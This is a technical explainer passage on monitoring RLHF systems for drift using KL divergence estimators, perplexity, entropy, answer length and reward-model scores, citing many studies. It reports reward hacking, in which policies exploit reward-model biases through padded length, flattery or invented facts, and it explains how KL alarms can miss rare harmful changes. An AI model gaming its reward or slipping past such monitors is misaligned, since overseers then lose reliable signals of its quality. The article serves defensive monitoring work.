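# Detecting Distribution Drift in RLHF Systems: Output Statistics, Reward-Model Scores and Perplexity

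## What is an RLHF system, and what counts as drift?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. It is one of the main steps in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. An RLHF system contains at least two trained models. One is the language model that answers users, called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The other is a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Drift is an unplanned change in either model or in the prompts that users send. Engineers look for it in statistics of the answers, in the reward model's scores, and in perplexity, a measure of how predictable a piece of text is to a language model.

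### Three stages of training

OpenAI used the classic RLHF recipe to build its InstructGPT models, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text, and hired about 40 contractors to provide the human feedback.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Engineers usually keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model and measure how far the policy has moved from it.

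Next comes the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and the team trained a second network to predict the rankings. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

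$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged (Lambert, 2025, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Ouyang's team shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. A monitor can't interpret a mean score of 1.3 by itself, and two separately trained reward models do not share a scale. The scores are also imprecise from the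 start. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by held-out groups of contractors, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is the reward minus a penalty:

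$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The last term is a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over prompts and weighted by $\beta$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate.

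RLHF training has become more complex since 2022. According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds of training, and some laboratories train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. For mathematics and coding, automatic checkers often replace the learned scorer. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also covers AI judges that replace human annotators. These systems still have the parts that matter for monitoring: a policy, something that scores its outputs, and an earlier model to compare it with.

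### KL divergence, perplexity and entropy

All three quantities are averages of log-probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens.

**KL divergence** measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

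The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The divergence is $0.5\ln 2 + 0.5\ln\frac{2}{3} \approx 0.144$ nats. Swapping the two models gives about 0.131, so the order matters. Identical models give zero. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so engineers sample answers from the policy and average $\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

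**Perplexity** is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

Four tokens of probability 0.25 each give a perplexity of $\exp(\ln 4) = 4$, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A low value means that the text is predictable under the model. A perplexity has to be reported with the name of the scoring model, since the same text can be predictable under one model and unlikely under another.

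**Entropy** measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are: $H = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. Four equally likely tokens give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.17. Entropy depends only on these probabilities, while perplexity also depends on which tokens actually appeared, so a model can have low entropy and still assign high perplexity to text that someone else wrote.

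### Three moving parts

The average reward score of a running system depends on the prompts, the policy and the scorer, which appear in the first term of the training objective as $\rho$, $\pi$ and $r$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the same parts in reinforcement learning terms: prompts supply the starting states, the language model is the policy, and the reward has to come from data because the environment does not provide one.

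Suppose answers to coding questions average a score of 2, answers to medical questions average −1, and 80% of prompts concern coding. The overall mean is 1.4. If the share of coding prompts falls to 60%, the mean drops to 0.8, although neither the policy nor the reward model has changed. A worse policy could produce the same drop. So could a retrained reward model that scores every answer 0.6 lower, because the zero point of its scale is arbitrary. The mean can't distinguish these causes unless two of the three components (prompts, policy and reward model) are held fixed.

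Drift is an unintended and unapproved change over time in the distribution of prompts, answers or scores. The definition excludes intended changes because reinforcement learning is meant to change the policy, so KL divergence is expected to rise from zero during training. Determining whether a change was intended requires a record of decisions, because a statistical test can show that answers have become 30% longer but not whether anyone asked for that.

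*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines drift more broadly, as any change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. That definition would also cover deliberate updates, although the cases that motivate it are side effects. In one study, fine-tuning on insecure computer code made a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Another found that entirely benign fine-tuning data can erode safety training. The narrower definition is more useful for an operator, who would otherwise get an alarm with every planned release.

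Monitoring also involves different work at different stages. During training, engineers have access to the token probabilities, the reference model and the reward model, and they choose the prompts. They expect the model to change and check whether it is changing in the right way. The main worry is overoptimization, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while real quality falls. Training can also malfunction, and Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence can indicate a bug or a broken model.

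After release, the policy is supposed to stay fixed while the prompts change, because users bring new topics and habits. In practice the policy may change too. Kaplan observes that providers update models without renaming them and that businesses fine-tune them for their own tasks. Outsiders who reach a closed model through an API cannot read its internal states and often have only its text to work with. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gives tracking unforeseen outputs and drift as a reason to monitor deployed AI systems. Based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, it judges that validated methods and even common terminology are still at an early stage.

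### Why the scorer gets worse as the policy moves

A reward model learns from the answers of one model and then scores the answers of another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that trained models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data. It argues that this problem is more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because fine-tuning can sometimes repair a failing policy if the reward model still works.

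Ackermann and colleagues make the argument precise. Call the supervised model $\pi^1$ and suppose that people have compared an unlimited number of its answers. Fitting a reward model to those comparisons yields the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that predict preferences best on $\pi^1$'s answers. After some training the policy has become $\pi^i$, and some other parameters $\theta^*$ would predict best on *its* answers. A reward model that could represent human preferences perfectly would make the two coincide. Real ones cannot, so fitting buys accuracy on common answers at the price of errors on rare ones, and the rare ones may be exactly what $\pi^i$ now produces. In terms of the Bradley-Terry loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the new answers,

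$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

with equality typically only at the first training step. More labels of the old kind do not close the gap.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse by pushing the policy towards high scores. Some answers score highly because the reward model overrates them. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, while optimization concentrates where its error is large. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that overoptimization is difficult to detect during training without labelled examples of the kinds of answers the policy now produces.

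Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, without new labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. On a summarization task with Pythia 1B, a small open model, their method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model instead of people. The method also resets the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the whole method raised it to 71.7%, so roughly a third of the improvement in that run came on top of the KL change. A stale reward model therefore does lower the win rate, but by less than the rise from 62.9% to 73.6% suggests.

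Similarly, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports faster training and better generalization when the reward model adapts continually to the current policy's answers. The weakness extends beyond RLHF in the narrow sense. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that many reward models degrade when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

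The obvious remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the current policy and train a new reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating the last two stages in this way. However, scores from before and after the replacement are not comparable, which makes monitoring harder.

### The baseline sample

Engineers can't detect drift from a perplexity of 6, a mean reward score of 1.3 or an average length of 240 tokens alone. They need to compare new data with a baseline sample, which consists of stored prompts, answers or scores from a period that someone has judged healthy. Reward scores can only be interpreted by comparison, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores and so doesn't define a zero point.

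Comparison also removes some errors. Kaplan, who uses an AI judge to rate answers, argues that the judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. That is right for constant biases, but the argument is less reliable when the bias concerns the property that changed. If a judge favours long answers and the answers have become longer, the bias shows up as an improvement.

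A baseline also shows how much measurements vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan's null test runs two independent samples from the same model through the whole procedure, and the difference should be zero to within noise. That noise can be considerable. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which repeated queries to the same version produced different answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

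The settings have to match too. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, it behaved indistinguishably from a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data were harmful. The same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the share of harmful data increased when reasoning was off. A monitor that compared only samples with reasoning on would have missed this change.

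Detecting drift requires choosing which past data to compare with. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes detection in general as a comparison of samples from different time windows. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses two versions of this comparison, one with a fixed baseline and one with a moving baseline. A fixed baseline is a static sample from before any drift, while a moving baseline is a sample of recent data that is updated over time. A moving baseline handles seasons and fashions well but can miss slow drift, because each week resembles the last. A fixed baseline catches slow drift, but someone must renew it after every approved change. It seems the better default for a released policy, which is supposed to stay the same. Window length matters with either baseline. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021)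 warns that small windows may produce false alarms and large ones may hide real changes.

The table lists the main signals. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. An anchor set is a fixed collection of items with stored human labels, which engineers score repeatedly to check the scorer.

| Signal | What it needs | Moving part it observes |
|---|---|---|
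| KL divergence from the reference model | Token probabilities from both models | Policy |
| Entropy | The policy's next-token probabilities | Policy |
| Perplexity of answers | Token probabilities from a fixed model | Policy, mixed with prompts unless these are fixed |
| Length, wording and two-sample tests on answers | Text only | Policy, mixed with prompts unless these are fixed |
| Perplexity of prompts | Token probabilities from a fixed model | Prompts |
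| Reward-model scores on new answers | A reward model | All three, mixed |
| Reward-model scores on an anchor set | A reward model and stored human labels | Scorer |

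## How far has the model moved from its starting point?

Engineers usually measure how far RLHF has moved a policy by estimating its KL divergence from the reference model, using the policy's answers to a set of prompts. The prompts have to stay the same between measurements, because a different mix of topics can change both the KL and the mean reward score even when the policy hasn't changed.

The log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Some teams report KL per answer and others per token, so the same drift can be reported as 17 nats for a 200-token answer or as 0.085 nats per token.

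### Estimating KL from samples

For a sampled token $y_t$, let

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The plain estimator averages the log-ratio itself:

$$k_1 = -\log w_t .$$

The log-ratio estimate of KL divergence is unbiased, so it averages out to the true KL over many samples. But its variance is high. Single values can be positive or negative, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative.

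Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short note whose formulas many RLHF libraries implement, proposed a correction:

$$k_3 = (w_t - 1) - \log w_t .$$

The added term $w_t-1$ averages to zero over samples from the policy, because $\sum \pi\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} = 1$, so the estimate stays unbiased. The term also tends to be high when $k_1$ is low, which cancels part of the noise. And since $\log w \le w-1$ for every positive $w$, no value of $k_3$ can be negative. (The note also covers $k_2 = \frac12(\log w_t)^2$, which has low variance but is biased.)

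Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, took a different route. At each position in a sampled answer they compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal V$, and add up the results:

$$\hat D_{\mathrm{RB}} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\pi(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})} .$$

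Here $M$ is the number of sampled answers. This technique, called Rao-Blackwellization, replaces a random draw with an exact average wherever one can be computed. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and the paper proves that its variance is at most that of $k_1$.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true divergence is $0.7\ln 1.4 + 0.2\ln\frac23 + 0.1\ln\frac12 \approx 0.085$ nats.

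| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | $k_1$ | $k_3$ | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.051 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.307 | 0.085 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.391 | 0.076 | 0 |

All three estimates are correct on average. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats takes about 1,500 independent draws with $k_1$ and about 58 with $k_3$. The zero in the last column applies only to one-token answers. In longer answers, the earlier tokens are still random, so some variance remains.

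The advantage of $k_3$ over $k_1$ shrinks as the two models move apart. Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and only 1.42 times for $k_3$. Most of this advantage was gone at a true KL of 0.5, where the figures were 2 and 1.7.

Amini and colleagues found that $k_3$ can be much less precise than the plain estimator. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. The fine-tuned model had moved 6.76 nats per answer from its starting point. With one answer per prompt, the plain estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the Rao-Blackwellized one 0.11, so the plain estimator needs roughly twice as many answers for the same precision. $k_3$ gave an estimate of 6.28 with a standard deviation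 of 2.54.

The problem arose because the paper applied $k_3$ to whole answers, where the ratio $w$ can be enormous. If the policy writes a negative review that the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write, that answer contributes −6.9 to $k_1$ and 992 to $k_3$. A few such answers make the average unreliable, and the paper attributes the shortfall from 6.76 to numerical instability. Training code usually computes $k_3$ token by token and adds up the values, which keeps the ratios much smaller. This per-token version remains reasonable despite the paper's result.

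The Rao-Blackwellized estimator seems the best choice for anyone who can run both models, since it adds little computation to what sampling already requires. However, it needs the full next-token distributions, whereas a sampled estimator needs only two numbers per token from each model (Amos, 2026, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*). A monitor is therefore limited to $k_1$ or $k_3$ if its logs hold only the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

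### When the estimate is wrong

According to its documentation, PyTorch's ready-made $k_3$ function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, gives an unbiased estimate only if the tokens came from the distribution whose probabilities go into the formula. This is easy to get wrong because many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling. If a server drops token C in the example but the monitor uses the full probabilities, $k_1$ averages 0.172 and $k_3$ averages 0.060. Neither average matches the correct figure, which is 0.085 for the full distribution and 0.277 for the truncated one that users actually get.

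Rounding is a smaller worry. It matters most when the true divergence is near zero, as it should be when a released policy is compared with its own release copy. In Amos's example, a standard $k_3$ calculation in 32-bit arithmetic returns exactly zero when the log-ratio is $10^{-8}$. An error that small couldn't affect a sensible alarm, but at lower precision rounding can hide larger differences. A null test like Kaplan's, which measures the model against itself on the same hardware and software, gives the noise floor.

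A correct measurement also doesn't guarantee a working penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examined what happens when training code uses these formulas to keep the policy close to its starting point. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model). Putting $k_1$ directly into the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without limiting drift, and some runs became unstable. $k_3$ gives a biased gradient in either position. Training collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward but was stable with it in the loss, which is the version made popular by GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. A KL coefficient in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence that anything is limiting drift, and the measured KL is better evidence.

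### How a small KL can hide a large change

Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's answers contain some bad habit, such as inventing a legal citation, and after training 1% of the policy's answers do. Call the old rate $b$ and the new rate $a$. The divergence splits exactly into a part for the habit's frequency and a part for everything else:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} + a\,D_{\text{with}} + (1-a)\,D_{\text{without}} .$$

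$D_{\text{with}}$ is the divergence among answers that have the habit, and $D_{\text{without}}$ is the divergence among answers that lack it. Both are zero if training changed only how often the habit appears. With $a=0.01$ and $b=0.001$, the first two terms sum to $0.0230-0.0090\approx 0.014$ nats per answer.

A tenfold rise in fabricated citations could therefore add 0.014 nats to a total that was 6.76 in the film-review experiment. Even with ten answers to each of the 512 prompts, that experiment's Rao-Blackwellized estimate had a standard deviation of 0.03, about twice the effect. Someone who knew to look for fabricated citations would detect the rise far more easily, because they would expect one case in 1,000 answers before training and ten after.

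Losing a behaviour can add just as little to the KL. Suppose the reference model refuses 5% of a set of prompts and the policy refuses 0.01%. The change in frequency adds only 0.051 nats, because the KL used in RLHF averages over the policy's answers, and the policy rarely refuses. Averaged over the reference model's answers instead, the same change adds 0.262 nats. Monitoring this second direction takes little compute, because the reference model's answers can be generated once, stored, and scored again with each new version of the policy.

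Averaging over tokens dilutes changes in the same way. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with rewards from an automatic checker instead of human preferences. The team gave both models the same partial answers and measured the difference at every token with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that can't exceed $\ln 2$. More than 83% of positions showed almost no difference under one training recipe, and more than 98% under another.

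The few remaining positions accounted for the improvement. When the team let the original model write and substituted a small share of the trained model's token choices, accuracy rose progressively to the trained model's level. A similarly small share of substitutions in the other direction lowered the trained model's accuracy to the original model's level. A mean of 0.01 nats per token might therefore reflect a small change at every position, or no change at 98% of positions and 0.5 nats at the other 2%. Storing the upper percentiles of per-token divergence as well as the mean helps distinguish these cases. Recording token position is also useful, because in these models the differences were largest near the start of an answer and rose slightly again towards the end.

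### Distance without direction

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the broader objection that KL compresses all the token-level ratios into one number, which doesn't show what the change means. They argue that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone and earn a high reward-model score while barely changing the overall KL, and that severe overoptimization routinely occurs under strict KL limits. Their table of detection methods lists KL tracking as needing little compute and suited to global shifts such as collapse. They consider signals from inside the models more promising for subtler failures.

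If the share of answers that contain a bulleted list rises from 50% to 58%, the KL divergence from the starting model is at least 0.013 nats, nearly the same as the minimum for the tenfold rise in invented citations. An operator looking only at the total can't tell the two changes apart.

The sycophancy example needs a qualification. A habit that spreads to every answer adds at least $-\ln b$ nats, where $b$ is its rate in the reference model. If 30% of the reference model's answers were already flattering, universal flattery could add as little as 1.2 nats. If only one in a thousand was, it would add at least 6.9, more than the whole shift in the film-review experiment, and a monitor would have a good chance of detecting it. The changes a monitor misses are those that remain rare or that amplify something the reference model already did often. Flattery and padding, which reward models often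 favour, probably belong to the second group.

In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find the files a programming assistant needs to fix a bug. They tried three reward designs and tracked KL divergence from a reference model in the usual way. The reward came from labelled files, so this wasn't RLHF in the narrow sense.

The first design multiplied the score for finding the right files and lines by a discount for excessive searching, and KL climbed to about 0.31 by step 900. The second design removed the discount from the reward and applied a different scaling to the advantage, the amount by which an answer beats other attempts at the same prompt. KL then settled at about 0.09, so the KL chart suggested that the problem was fixed.

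But the policy had begun to exploit length, because the new scaling implicitly rewarded long outputs that happened to score well. Its average output peaked near 2,000 tokens around steps 400 to 500. The second design's average file-finding score was 0.526, compared with 0.562 for the first. For the third design, the team removed the part of the reward based on line numbers, which the programming assistant never used. KL ended at 0.15 and the file-finding score at 0.576. The assistant also resolved its bugs with 19% fewer tokens than it used without a retrieval model, compared with 7% fewer under the second design.

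The version that stayed closest to the reference, as measured by KL, had the worst file-finding score. The comparison covers three designs on one task, and some of the differences are small. The assistant fixed 27.0% of 500 bugs with the first and third designs and 26.6% with the second, a gap of two bugs. Still, a token count clearly showed the length problem while KL looked healthy.

### The case for a general alarm

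KL is useful because it doesn't require guessing what might go wrong. Any large enough change in the answers will raise it, whereas a counter for invented citations will detect only that problem. KL may also give some indication of damage outside the task at hand.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether KL predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many different settings, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and coding. The KL between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, accounted for much of the loss on those benchmarks. A quadratic curve fitted the language-model results with an $R^2$ of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the fit reached 0.96 in a toy version with small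 image classifiers.

In the toy version, the team also worked out which set of correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its original distribution, and trained on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. The classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance itself matters, and not just the training method that usually keeps it small. Their KL averages over the original model's outputs, so it rises sharply when the trained model rarely produces something the original often did. This makes it a natural choice for predicting forgetting. The usual training penalty averages over the trained model's outputs instead, so a team that logs only the penalty is tracking a different quantity.

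Later evidence is less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and the drop in performance on other tasks, across its models, methods and datasets. When it compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, a larger KL did not always come with more forgetting. The KL estimates used 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the measured correlation somewhat.

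Nie (2026) found a sharper mismatch in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*. He trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in several ways and measured how much of its original score it kept on benchmarks of truthfulness and general knowledge. He measured drift with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples, here computed from the words in the models' partial answers.

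| Training method | Drift (MMD) | Share of old scores retained |
|---|---|---|
| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 0.00956 | 1.001 |
| Deliberately harsh supervised fine-tuning | 0.01093 | 0.826 |
| Distillation from the harshly trained model | 0.01092 | 0.952 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01098 | 0.990 |
| Distillation from the mildly trained model | 0.01470 | 0.981 |

In the distillation runs, the student model began an answer, the teacher continued it, and the student learned from the continuation. Three of the methods produced almost identical drift, yet one lost 17% of the old scores and another 1%. The largest drift in the table came with a loss of only 2%. Nie attributes the difference to the text on which each method corrects the model. Reinforcement learning and this form of distillation use text the model would write itself, while supervised fine-tuning uses text from another source.

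This experiment used one small model and one target task, and MMD on word features is a cruder measure than KL. It may well have missed differences that token probabilities would have revealed, so the result doesn't refute the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found. But it does make it hard to treat any single distance as a measure of damage. An operator whose KL alarm goes off has good reason to rerun the old benchmarks, and will have to do so to find out whether the model has lost 1% or 17%.

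## What do the length and perplexity of the model's answers show?

Answer length, entropy and the perplexity of the policy's own answers take almost no extra computation to log during training, because the training program already has the text and its token probabilities. Unlike KL, they don't require a second model. They are mainly useful for detecting when a policy's answers have narrowed to one style of writing, which often isn't visible in the reward curve.

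### Healthy curves, worse answers

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) documents a failure of this kind. The team, from Fudan University and ByteDance, trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. They used plain PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

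When people and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the supervised model's, higher rewards did not correspond to better answers. The usual measures did not reveal the problem, since the reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its answers became uniformly longer and their perplexity fell. KL divergence from the supervised model also shifted markedly, and the reward scores developed a long tail.

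The reward model's mistakes suggest how this happened. In the Chinese test comparisons where it disagreed most with people, it preferred notably longer answers, some of which contained invented facts. For a question about the gymnast Zou Kai, for example, it scored a long answer with the wrong birth date and birthplace much higher than a short correct one.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that length, perplexity and KL are better indicators of training stability than reward or loss. They found that these metrics can reveal serious deviations but can't easily distinguish two models of similar ability. They also proposed no alarm threshold, and one derived from a single 7-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't transfer to other models.

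### Why falling perplexity can be a bad sign

Perplexity is measured here on the policy's own answers, so a policy that always uses the same phrases will have very low perplexity, whether or not those phrases answer the question. Low perplexity is normally a good sign because it is measured on other people's writing and means that the model predicts that writing well.

The log-perplexity of freshly sampled answers estimates the policy's average entropy per token, because the entropy at each step is defined as the average of $-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ over the tokens that the policy might draw. When a policy goes from four equally likely tokens to one with a probability of 0.97, as in the earlier entropy example, its perplexity on its own text falls from 4 to about 1.18. If the reference model still assigns equal probability to all four, its perplexity on the same text stays at 4. The gap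 between the two log-perplexities, 1.22 nats, is the KL divergence per token.

The link holds only if the system samples from the full distribution. A lower sampling temperature, or a rule that drops unlikely tokens, makes the text more predictable and lowers the measured perplexity even if the model has not changed. So a monitor should log the sampling settings with the perplexity.

Length can also lower perplexity by itself. A 100-token answer that averages 1 nat per token has a perplexity of 2.72. If the policy adds 100 tokens of boilerplate at 0.2 nats each, the average drops to 0.6 nats and the perplexity to 1.82, although the original 100 tokens are as unpredictable as before. Computing perplexity over only the first 100 tokens of every answer distinguishes padding from a narrowing of the policy.

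Length and perplexity also change in healthy runs. Zheng and colleagues tried many ways of restraining PPO, and all of them produced similar shifts in both measures early in training, which the team suspected came from a bias in the reward model's preferences. Only a penalty on KL or on low entropy kept training stable for long. Their final recipe, which included a KL penalty, ran stably for 10,000 steps, and human judges clearly preferred the resulting models to the supervised ones. An alarm set to go off at the first change in length would therefore go off in every run, so checking whether the curves level off is more informative.

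### How much of the reward is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent progress comes from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three tasks: WebGPT (questions that need long answers, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue, with machine-generated preferences).

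To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket:

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{before}}\big).$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is the mean reward in that bucket. Dividing the non-length reward gain (NRG) by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that length doesn't explain.

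| Task | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is somewhat unreliable because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets contained both old and new ones. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%.

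The last column comes from a separate experiment that replaced the reward model with the score $1-|\text{length}/L-1|$, where $L$ is a target length. This reward did about as well as the learned one against the supervised model. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged just 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive text instead of repetition. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53%.

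The reward models were the main source of the length bias. Within a batch, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Balancing the WebGPT training data by length removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing. Another intervention halved the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, so a reward model can depend less on length and still be as accurate.

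These are small models from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The bucket comparison is still worth running on any system because it needs only stored answers and their scores. If the reward has risen by 0.8 overall but hardly at all among answers of equal length, most of the increase comes from answers getting longer.

### Entropy falls as a run improves

More recent work tracks entropy directly. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the usual definition. With $\mathcal H_t$ as the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$,

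$$\mathcal H(\pi) = \mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathcal H_t\Big].$$

Each answer counts equally here, however long it is.

Most of this research concerns mathematics and coding, where an automatic checker provides the reward. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy dropped almost immediately in every case and kept sliding towards zero while test scores rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and achieved 76% of their eventual improvement. A simple curve fitted the trade-off, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) also reports:

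$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal H} + b,$$

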